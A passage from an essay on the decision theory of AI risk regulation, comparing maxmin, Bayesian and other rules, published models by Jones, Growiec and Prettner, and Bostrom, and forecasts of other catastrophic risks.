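With no background risk, proceeding is worth $(1-p)(1+b)$. This falls as the danger rises and grows with the benefit, so its lowest value combines the highest admissible danger with the lowest admissible benefit:

$$\min V(\text{proceed}) = (1-p_{\max})(1+b_{\min}).$$

The worst case depends on the lowest possible benefit, $b_{\min}$, and not on the highest. Suppose the regulator widens the range by adding new values of $b$ while keeping all the old ones. The worst case stays the same if all the new values lie above $b_{\min}$, and gets worse if any lies below it. Rejecting is still worth 1, so wider uncertainty about benefits can change the verdict from "proceed" to "reject", but never from "reject" to "proceed".

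In the common example, the worst case of proceeding falls from 0.945 to $0.90 \times 1 = 0.90$. The regulator therefore becomes slightly more opposed to AI after learning that it might do ten times as much good as she had assumed, or none at all.

A Bayesian would respond to the same uncertainty in the opposite way, by switching from rejecting to proceeding. If she spreads her confidence evenly over both ranges and treats danger and benefit as independent, the mean danger is 5.5% and the mean benefit is 0.25. Proceeding is then worth about 1.18, up from 0.992 when the benefit was fixed at 0.05.

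Maxmin puts all the weight on the worst case, so it ignores good news about the top of the range, which seems wrong. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a softer rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst values. Proceeding is worth $0.99 \times 1.5$, or 1.485, at best and 0.90 at worst, so someone who follows Hurwicz's rule will proceed unless she puts more than about 83% of the weight on the worst case.

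What would change the verdict under maxmin is a higher floor. With the danger at 0.10, proceeding beats rejecting only if

$$b_{\min} > \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.111.$$

If the danger could be as high as 10%, AI would have to be guaranteed, barring catastrophe, to make life at least 11% better than it would otherwise have been. At 25%, the guaranteed improvement would have to exceed a third. Evidence that narrowed the range of $b$ from 0–0.5 to 0.12–0.15 would make AI acceptable at a danger of 10%, even though it would also rule out the largest benefits. Someone who wants to persuade a maxmin regulator should therefore show that modest benefits are reliable rather than that enormous ones are possible. If AI might leave people alive but worse off, through mass unemployment or tyranny for instance, $b$ could be −0.1, and proceeding at a danger of 10% would be worth only 0.81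 at worst.

### When a wide range of benefits does no harm

Sunstein's breakeven analysis can look like a counterexample. He imagines a new technology, perhaps some use of AI, that costs $500 million and brings benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion. Nobody can say which figures in that range are more likely. He concludes that a ban would be a mistake, and maxmin gives the same result, even though the highest estimate of the benefits is more than 800 times the lowest.

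Even the low end of the range exceeds the cost, so society gains at least $100 million. The unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if it does better under every admissible estimate, also favors the technology. None of these methods requires more information about the benefits.

If the smallest estimate is lowered to $400 million and everything else stays the same, breakeven analysis no longer settles the matter, because the benefits might not cover the cost. The unanimity rule ranks neither option above the other. Maxmin requires banning the technology, which avoids a possible loss of $100 million but gives up a possible gain of $499.5 billion.

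The common example is like this second case. The break-even benefit is 0.111 at a danger of 10% and about 0.01 at a danger of 1%, and both values fall inside the range from 0 to 0.5. The regulator can then use break-even analysis to identify what she needs to find out, namely whether AI would improve life by at least 11%, but not to decide what to do if she fails to find out.

### How much danger would faster growth justify?

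To judge whether an 11% improvement is a demanding requirement, we need a way to measure how much better life could get. Economists usually begin with consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it. Jones says that his risk figures are made up, and uses them to study what the planner's best choice depends on.

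The planner keeps the AI running as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. She stops when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes $c$, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, then $g/\delta$ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5. That is already below 6, so she never switches the AI on.

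How far consumption must grow before $v$ reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. A higher coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility, means that extra consumption loses its value faster. At a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. At 3, she stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

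The 33% depends on the yearly risk, so it is not a general limit on acceptable risk. The same planner accepts no risk when the yearly figure is 2%, because the expected harm from each year's risk then outweighs the benefit of that year's growth. If she follows maxmin and knows only that the yearly risk is either 1% or 2%, she never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

The low figures arise because utility is bounded whenever risk aversion is above 1, so no amount of consumption can raise well-being past a certain point. At a coefficient of 2, Jones's formula for the well-being in a year of life is $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is consumption, set to 1 for an American today, and death counts as 0. A year of life today is therefore worth 6. Multiplying consumption by 55 raises that to 6.98, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. In the common model, infinite consumption starting tomorrow would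 give a $b$ of only one sixth.

Jones also considers a one-off choice, which is closer to the common model. Adopting AI brings an immediate risk of extinction and, if all goes well, 10% growth instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% at 3. Even if AI brought infinite consumption at once, the limits at 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. A $b$ of one sixth would by itself justify a risk of 14%, but ordinary growth would eventually have brought people much of the way to the ceiling, so AI's added benefit justifies only half that risk.

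The 4.9% cutoff corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.05, so the benefit in the one-sided calculation was roughly what faster growth is worth to someone with a risk aversion of 2.

### A much stricter answer from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about an AI that takes over running the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 40% a year. If growth reaches 30% and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, she accepts a 45% chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility. At a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, she accepts 0.28%. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but their table lists 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) At a risk aversion of 2, she accepts about one chance in 87,000.

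They also suppose that extinction is certain and ask how long it must be delayed for the growth to be worth having. The delay must be at least 42 years with logarithmic utility and 196 years with a risk aversion of 1.5. They conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, and that a planner who cannot eliminate the risk may prefer not to build such an AI.

The 0.28% figure is so far below Jones's partly because the two models value life differently. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, roughly its value for Americans now. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and the figures in their table fit starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. People who start that far above the minimum have almost nothing to gain from growth. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the implied value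 of a year of life is about 430 years' consumption, far more than people's behaviour suggests. If we keep their growth and discount rates but value a year of life at six years' consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

So the very low cutoffs deserve less weight than they might at first seem to. Still, if well-being has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already near it, no rate of growth can justify much danger.

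### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a risk aversion of 3.

The ceiling on well-being limits how good a single year can be, but longer life adds years without having to make any of them better. Jones says that deaths avoided are "in the same units" as extinction. His planner discounts future years at 2%, made up of 1% for impatience (net of births) and 1% for the chance of dying, so a constant stream of well-being is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ years of it. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises the value to $1/0.015 \approx 67$ years, a gain of one third that justifies an extinction risk of up to $1 - 50/67$, or 25%. Lower mortality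 accounts for nearly all of the increase in Jones's cutoffs, and faster growth adds a few points.

In Jones's model, a guaranteed fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.8%, even with no extra growth, is just enough for a cautious regulator to accept a danger of 10%.

Concern for future generations can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts the future less has more to lose from extinction, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because a patient planner also values the extra years of life more. This result depends on how many people there will be. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a larger population. He similarly finds an acceptable risk of 50% in a simpler world where the same number of people are born each year and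 live twice as long. But if the Earth can support only so many people at once, longer lives would mean fewer births and the same number of people alive at any time. A planner who simply adds up well-being across generations would then gain nothing from longer lives, and would accept no risk for them.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures benefits in years of life rather than consumption. He asks whether people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

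Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. Bostrom also considers a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, and in that case the cutoff is $1 - 40/60$, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cutoffs would be about 99% and 67%.

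In the common model, going from 40 years to 1,400 gives $b = 34$, and going from 40 to 60 gives $b = 0.5$. Bostrom's modest case is therefore at the top of the range of $b$ in the common example. Each of the other cutoffs also corresponds to a value of $b$, which makes the models easier to compare.

| Model and assumptions | Highest acceptable danger | Equivalent $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.003 |
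| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% | 0.02 |
| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| Jones, the same with mortality halved | 29% | 0.41 |
| Bostrom, 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Jones, 10% growth, nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 0.54 |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, logarithmic utility | 45% | 0.83 |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 34 |

A regulator who follows maxmin and isn't sure which of Bostrom's two gains to expect must use the smaller one. Her cutoff is then 33%, regardless of the possibility of living for 1,400 years. If the evidence also leaves open that superintelligence would add no years and improve nothing else, her cutoff is zero, and she rejects superintelligence at any positive danger.

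She might have good reason to leave that possibility open. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He expects much more from superintelligence, but she may hesitate to treat that as guaranteed. Medicine might also improve without AI. If that brought life expectancy to 60 years, the smaller of Bostrom's gains would disappear, but the larger would barely change, since 1,400 years against 60 still gives a cutoff of 96%.

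However, the guarantee she needs is not very large. At a danger of 10%, a guaranteed gain of about four and a half years on top of the 40 would be enough. It seems more useful to argue about whether AI would reliably add that much to the average life than about whether anyone will live to 1,400.

The table also mixes disagreements about AI with disagreements about value. We might eventually learn from trials how many years AI adds to life, but not how much a doubling of income should matter to someone who is already rich. Economists estimate risk aversion from people's choices, but Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's attitude to ups and downs in her own consumption may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction. A regulator who includes every such value in the admissible set will end up with the cutoff of whoever cares least about gains. If she settles on a risk aversion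 of 2 or 3 and on Jones's value of life, the remaining dispute is about mortality. Her cutoff is then at least 26.5% if AI is certain to halve mortality, and may be as low as 1.9% if that isn't certain.

### Whose years, and at whose risk?

Some of the much criticism of Bostrom's 97% cutoff concerns its assumption that additional years of life keep their full value. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. In his later models of when to launch, he gives additional years somewhat less value. If we reduce their value to the same degree in the simple choice of whether to launch, the cutoffs fall only from 97% to about 93% and from 33% to about 26%.

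A more drastic view is that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. This would put a ceiling on the value of longevity, much like the one on consumption, and remove most of the benefit for anyone who can already expect to reach that age. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue later years because those years now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence of how anyone would value a nine-hundredth year.

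Average life expectancy also ignores who gets the years. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, his calculation favors a launch that hardly anyone would accept, in which 96% of people are certain to die and the other 4% live for 1,400 years. The average is $0.04 \times 1400 = 56$ years, which is more than 40.

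The gains could be concentrated even if nobody dies. Suppose a successful launch gives 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and leaves everyone else with 40. The average is 176 years and the cutoff is 77%, but nine people in ten would take the risk and gain nothing. For a person who doesn't know whether she would be in the tenth that gains, the lowest admissible benefit is zero. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, but this is true only if the treatments reach them. He acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but leaves the broader questions of distribution outside the scope of his paper.

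Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's analysis considers only people alive today. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people to care about the far future. Bostrom openly describes the restriction as one of several ways to look at the problem, leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it. He holds that researchers are responsible for what they choose to work out first.

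It is fair to calculate what a single moral view implies, and the title of Bostrom's paper does mention existing people. But existing people care about more than their own survival, and Häggström has a stronger case when he objects that the calculation leaves most of this out. He suspects that ordinary people, asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand years of life, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would think the question was crazy. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. He says a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, so the two wishes roughly cancel out. This works for living relatives but not for a person who wants humanity to continue after everyone she knows is dead, because nobody holds an opposing wish that would cancel hers.

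Häggström also points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Voters would face different gambles, since $b$ might seem very large to an 80-year-old with heart failure and close to zero to a healthy parent of small children.

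## The risks that remain if AI is rejected

The calculations so far have set the background risk at zero, so rejecting AI was worth exactly 1. But a world without AI could still suffer a pandemic or a nuclear war. In the common example, the chance of such a catastrophe is between 5% and 30%. Rejecting AI is therefore risky too, and a cautious regulator has to compare the risks of both options.

### When both options could end in extinction

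Outcome maximin compares the worst possible outcome of each option and ignores how likely it is. If humanity could die out with or without AI, the options tie, even if extinction is a thousand times more likely under one than under the other. Someone who rejects AI because of outcome maximin therefore loses her argument once she admits that, even without AI, an engineered virus has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone.

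One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. In the common model, the next-worst outcome is survival, which is better with AI if $b$ is positive. The tie-breaker then favours proceeding even if the chance of catastrophe with AI is 99%, so a rule adopted to avoid catastrophe would ignore how likely catastrophe is.

It seems better to reintroduce probabilities. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no weight to other benefits. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects it even for people who care above all about the far future, arguing that many other projects have expected value comparable to that of reducing existential risk. Maxipok also requires a single probability of an OK outcome for each option, which the regulator doesn't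 have.

### Futures worse than extinction

This tie assumes that extinction is the worst thing that can happen. Suppose AI could trap humanity in a permanent tyranny so miserable that it would be worse than extinction, and nothing as bad could happen without AI. Outcome maximin would then require rejecting AI, however unlikely the tyranny. If human dictators could impose an equally bad tyranny without AI, the options would tie again.

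Futures like these can even make extinction look attractive. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) imagines a donor with three choices. She can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that makes human extinction less likely, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. The future could go in four ways.

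| Future | Value | Probability if she keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | $10^{11}$ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life. Either charity would change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures would adjust in proportion. A donor who maximises expected utility should support the Happy Future Fund, because it adds much more to the chance of the happy future than to that of the miserable one. Her gift would do as much good as about a billion years of extremely happy life.

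Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Imagine a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve and see 49 for certain, or visit another and have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip is better on average, but it seems quite reasonable to choose the first. Buchak represents such caution with a function $R$, which transforms the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Pettigrew uses $R(x) = x^{1.5}$, which makes an even chance of 100 birds worth about 35 certain ones. The weights on the happy and the miserable future are then

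$$R(10^{-5}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-8} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - R(1 - 10^{-7}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but gets almost five times the weight, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew is agnostic about this conclusion, and he expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with the moral assumptions behind it. The conclusion also depends on very small differences in probability. If the chance of the miserable future were one in thirty million instead of one in ten million, a donor with the same attitude to risk should switch to the Happy Future Fund. The chance would have to be even lower for a more cautious donor to switch, but nobody can estimate the chance of a billion-year dystopia with anything like this precision.

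His argument concerns risk rather than ambiguity, because the donor knows all the probabilities. Maxmin can lead to the same conclusion without any special aversion to risk. If the evidence doesn't rule out that a long miserable future is more likely than a long happy one, the lowest expected utility of human survival is far below zero, so certain extinction would be better by that rule.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that such a donor could spend her money better. Whatever her attitude to risk, it is better to achieve a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future by making good and middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. She could fund work against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, for example. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. People will not all stop having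 children, so someone who wanted to hasten extinction would have to burn fossil fuels, build terrible weapons or speed up AI, and each of these could leave people alive in a worse world. AI, for instance, might take power from humanity without killing it off.

The availability of better uses for the money seems to be a decisive reason not to fund extinction, at least if direct work to prevent miserable futures has some chance of success. But it doesn't settle whether to reject AI, because a regulator would have to know whether AI makes a lasting tyranny more or less likely.

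Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should still be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines the leader of a group of roped climbers who must decide, with no time to consult them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather go down, and he thinks she should lead the whole group down. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suspect that this intuition comes from a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, which is close to Häggström's complaint about AI companies. They add that our choices may affect what attitudes to risk future people have, in which case we have no settled attitude to defer to.

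### The worst case for each option

Maxmin expected utility can usually compare the options even when both could end in extinction. Let every catastrophe be worth 0 again. Rejecting is worth $1-q$, or 0.70 when the background risk is at its highest. Proceeding is worth least when the danger and the background risk are at their highest and the offset and the benefit are at their lowest:

$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.30) \times 1 = 0.90 \times 0.76 = 0.684.$$

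Maxmin still rejects AI, but the gap between the options is now only 0.016, down from 0.10 with no background risk. The background risk lowers the value of both options, but it lowers the value of rejecting AI more, because AI would remove at least a fifth of that risk.

To find the highest danger that the regulator could accept, set the benefit at 0. Proceeding is better when

$$(1-p)(1 - q + rq) > 1 - q,$$

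which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{rq}{1 - q + rq}.$$

The numerator is the background risk that AI removes, and the denominator is the chance of escaping the rest. Both options do worst when $q$ is highest, and proceeding also does worst when $r$ is lowest, so a maxmin regulator uses those values. In the common example, they give $0.06/0.76$, or 7.9%, so a danger of 10% is too high. If new evidence ruled out any danger above 5%, proceeding would be worth $0.95 \times 0.76 = 0.722$ at worst, and maxmin would favour it over rejecting.

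Other modest changes would also reverse the verdict, even with the danger still at 10%. It would be enough to show that AI removes at least 26% of the background risk instead of 20%. A guaranteed benefit of 2.4% would also be enough, whereas the regulator needed more than 11% when there was no background risk. Evidence that the background risk might be as high as 36% would reverse the verdict as well. Such evidence makes the future look worse and more uncertain but helps the case for AI, which wider uncertainty about benefits could never do.

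However, high background risk strengthens the worst-case argument for proceeding only if AI is sure to reduce that risk. Suppose AI might bring neither benefit nor offset, so that $b$ and $r$ could both be 0. The worst-case value of proceeding is then $(1-p)(1-q)$. For any positive danger from AI, this is less than $1-q$, the value of rejecting it, unless catastrophe is certain anyway. Maxmin therefore rejects AI however high the background risk, short of certainty. For example, if the background risk is 90% and the danger from AI is 10%, rejecting is worth 0.10 and proceeding is worth 0.09 at worst. Maxmin rejects AI here even though AI might remove all of the background risk, which would make proceeding worth at least 0.90.

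This is hard to accept. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying from her illness. A drug might cure her or might do nothing, and it has a 10% chance of killing her. Under maxmin she should refuse it, but few of us would call her reckless if she took it. The verdict also depends heavily on the assumption that the drug might do nothing. If it were certain to cut the risk from her illness by even 2%, from 90% to 88.2%, her chance of surviving with the drug would be at least $0.90 \times 0.118 \approx 0.106$. That is higher than the 0.10 she has without it, so under maxmin she should take it. When the background risk is very high, a regulator should look hard at whether an offset of exactly zero is credible.

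AI could also add to the background risk, for instance by helping terrorists make a pathogen. If the offset might be as low as −0.1, proceeding is worth $0.90 \times 0.67 = 0.603$ at worst. Even if the system posed no danger of its own, proceeding would be worth only 0.67 at worst, less than rejecting the system, so no level of danger is acceptable without some guaranteed benefit. At a danger of 10%, the regulator would need a guaranteed benefit of about 16% to justify proceeding. A high background risk now counts against AI, because AI could add more to it.

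The gap would also widen if AI were the only possible source of futures worse than extinction. If an AI catastrophe were worth −1 instead of 0, the worst-case value of proceeding in the common example would fall from 0.684 to 0.584.

### Limits on AI danger and limits on total risk

A regulator may prefer to announce a numerical limit on danger and refuse any system that might exceed it. The formula gives the limit she should choose if AI brings no guaranteed benefit.

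| Highest background risk ($q$) | Limit if AI removes at least 20% of it | Limit if AI removes at least 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 17.6% |

When the background risk is small, the limit is roughly the amount of risk that AI is sure to remove. For example, if AI is sure to remove one fifth of a 1% background risk, the limit is about 0.2%. The limit is somewhat higher when the background risk is large, because an AI catastrophe does no further harm if something else would have destroyed the world anyway.

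No single limit suits every row of the table. Aaronson's 2% is about right if the background risk could be 10% and AI is sure to remove a fifth of it. If AI is sure to remove the same share, the limit would need to be a tenth as high when the background risk is at most 1%, and about four times as high when the background risk could be 30%.

The limit also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up for as long as the world is exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If the background risk is a state risk of 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. If AI would remove a fifth of that risk, a regulator who counts ten years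 can accept at most a 0.2% danger from AI, while one who counts a hundred can accept up to 2.1%, even if they agree about the size of every risk.

A limit on AI danger can also lead to the wrong conclusion about total risk, the chance of catastrophe from any source. Suppose the limit is 2% and AI again removes a fifth of the background risk.

- With a background risk of 1% and an AI danger of 1%, the system passes. Yet the total risk rises from 1% to 1.8%.
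- With a background risk of 30% and an AI danger of 5%, the system fails. Yet it would have lowered the total risk from 30% to 27.8%.

Limiting the total risk instead would prevent both mistakes only if the limit happened to be set at the right level. If the law allowed a total risk of at most 25%, both options would exceed the limit in the second case, and the regulator would still have to decide which was worse. She needs to compare the total risk with AI to the total risk without it.

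McAleese does compare them, and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the danger from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. His conclusion fits the formula if $r$ is 1, because the highest acceptable danger is then $q$. He assumes something close to this, since he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals would be powerful enough to remove all further risks. But a cautious regulator can't assume that $r$ is 1, so her limit is lower.

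A limit on AI danger still has a practical advantage, because developers can be expected to test their own systems but can hardly be expected to estimate the chance of nuclear war. The regulator could use total risk to set the limit on AI danger, require developers to meet only that limit, and revise it when the background risk changes.

### If others build the system anyway

A ban in one country may only move the work to another. If a fraction $s$ of the AI danger remains after rejection, rejecting is worth

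$$V(\text{reject}) = (1 - sp)(1-q).$$

In the common example, rejecting AI is worth $0.70 \times (1 - 0.1s)$ at worst, where $s$ is the leakage, the share of AI's danger that remains after rejection. This falls below 0.684, the worst-case value of proceeding, when leakage is above about 23%. Rejecting is worth 0.665 if half the danger remains and 0.63 if all of it does. Since maxmin uses the highest admissible leakage, a regulator who wants to reject AI would have to show that the ban removes at least 77% of the danger.

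Rejection with leakage is like an insurance policy that might not pay out. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, an economics article about such policies, finds that ambiguity aversion lowers demand for them. People who buy less cover for this reason doubt that the policy will pay out, and they aren't being careless.

The 23% figure rests on a strong assumption, however. It lets a rival's AI endanger the whole world but gives the world none of its protection against other catastrophes. Suppose instead that the same fraction $s$ of the offset also remains after rejection. At worst, rejecting is then worth

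$$(1 - 0.1s)(0.70 + 0.06s),$$

which stays above 0.684 until leakage is complete. Maxmin would reject AI at any lower level of leakage. The argument that someone else will build it therefore supports proceeding here only if the danger spreads more easily than the protection. That is plausible if a runaway system could attack anyone while its makers kept their new defences to themselves. It is less plausible for a vaccine that a foreign company is eager to sell.

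Proceeding may also speed up a race and make AI more dangerous. According to McAleese, a developer has to work out both how to make a superintelligence and how to give it the right goals for it to be safe. A harmful one requires only the first, so a developer that skipped the second might win the race. In the model, $p$ is then higher if the country joins the race. Suppose that leakage is 50%, with no leaked offset, so that rejecting is worth 0.665. Proceeding falls to the same value if joining raises the danger from 10% to 12.5%, and maxmin favours staying out if the danger would rise any further.

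Rejecting AI could also increase the danger if a ban stopped careful developers while careless ones continued. McAleese worries that small laboratories may be unable to afford safety teams, and he expects large ones to be easier to inspect. The regulator therefore needs to know how her rivals would respond to each choice, as well as whether they would continue without her.

### Why more caution can mean less prevention

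Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, distinguish self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller if it happens, from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. Under the conditions they study, ambiguity aversion increases spending on self-insurance but, contrary to what one might expect, can reduce spending on self-protection. Their model is less extreme than maxmin but works in a similar way, because an ambiguity-averse person acts as if the bad probabilities were more likely than she thinks they are.

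A homeowner with logarithmic utility has $100,000, and a flood would leave her with $20,000. The chance of a flood is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and a barrier would lower it by one percentage point wherever it falls in that range. If she used the average figure of 20%, she would pay up to about $900 for the barrier. If she followed maxmin, she would use 30% and pay only about $735. She would pay less because the higher figure makes it more likely that she will buy the barrier and be flooded anyway, when she could least afford the expense.

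The result depends on how the precaution changes the range of probabilities. Alary and colleagues report that the economist Snow found the opposite when prevention reduces the risk by the same proportion in every scenario. If the barrier removed a twentieth of the risk, it would lower a 20% chance to 19% and a 30% chance to 28.5%. The cautious homeowner would then pay about $1,100, more than the $900 she would pay if she used the average.

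Rejecting AI is a form of self-protection because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by giving up some benefits. But the flood example does not carry over directly to extinction, because nobody would be left to miss the benefits. In *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, Treich (2010) finds that ambiguity aversion makes people willing to pay more to reduce a risk of death, provided that extra wealth is worth more to them alive than dead. They will pay more because money matters less to someone who thinks she may well be dead anyway. However, in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018) find that ambiguity aversion alone does not guarantee that people will pay more when they perceive more ambiguity.

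When there are other catastrophes to worry about, caution can weaken the case for rejecting AI, even if the loss is extinction. Suppose the AI danger is known to be 5%, AI brings no benefit, and it is certain to remove a fifth of the background risk. Only the background risk is uncertain, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. A regulator who uses the average, 17.5%, finds that rejecting is worth 0.825 and proceeding 0.817, so she rejects AI. A regulator who follows maxmin assumes the worst case, 30%. She finds that rejecting is worth 0.70 and proceeding 0.722, so she approves it.

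## Evidence on how AI changes other catastrophic risks

The common example assumes that AI would remove at least a fifth of a background risk of up to 30%. The lowest possible offset needs the most scrutiny, because a regulator using maxmin would reject AI if the offset might be zero and AI had no guaranteed benefit. The regulator therefore needs to know how likely the other catastrophes are and whether AI would reliably make them less likely.

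### How likely are other catastrophes?

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). As McAleese reports them, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from a further group of human-made dangers. He puts it at 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. These add up to about 9%, slightly less than the 10% he gives to AI.

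Ord uses "existential catastrophe" to mean anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so it need not kill everyone. He also asked readers not to take the figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The institute recruited 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-run events unusually accurately in earlier contests. Participants gave forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and debated in teams. Because outcomes in 2100 won't be known for decades, the institute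 rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100, using the specialists in each field. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

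| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

If nuclear weapons and pathogens are independent dangers, the superforecasters' figures imply a background risk of about 5.7% for catastrophe and 0.09% for extinction, and the specialists' figures imply about 11.5% and 1.6%. All four are well below 30%, the top of the range in the common example. The model also assigns every catastrophe a value of zero, which suits extinction much better than the death of a tenth of humanity.

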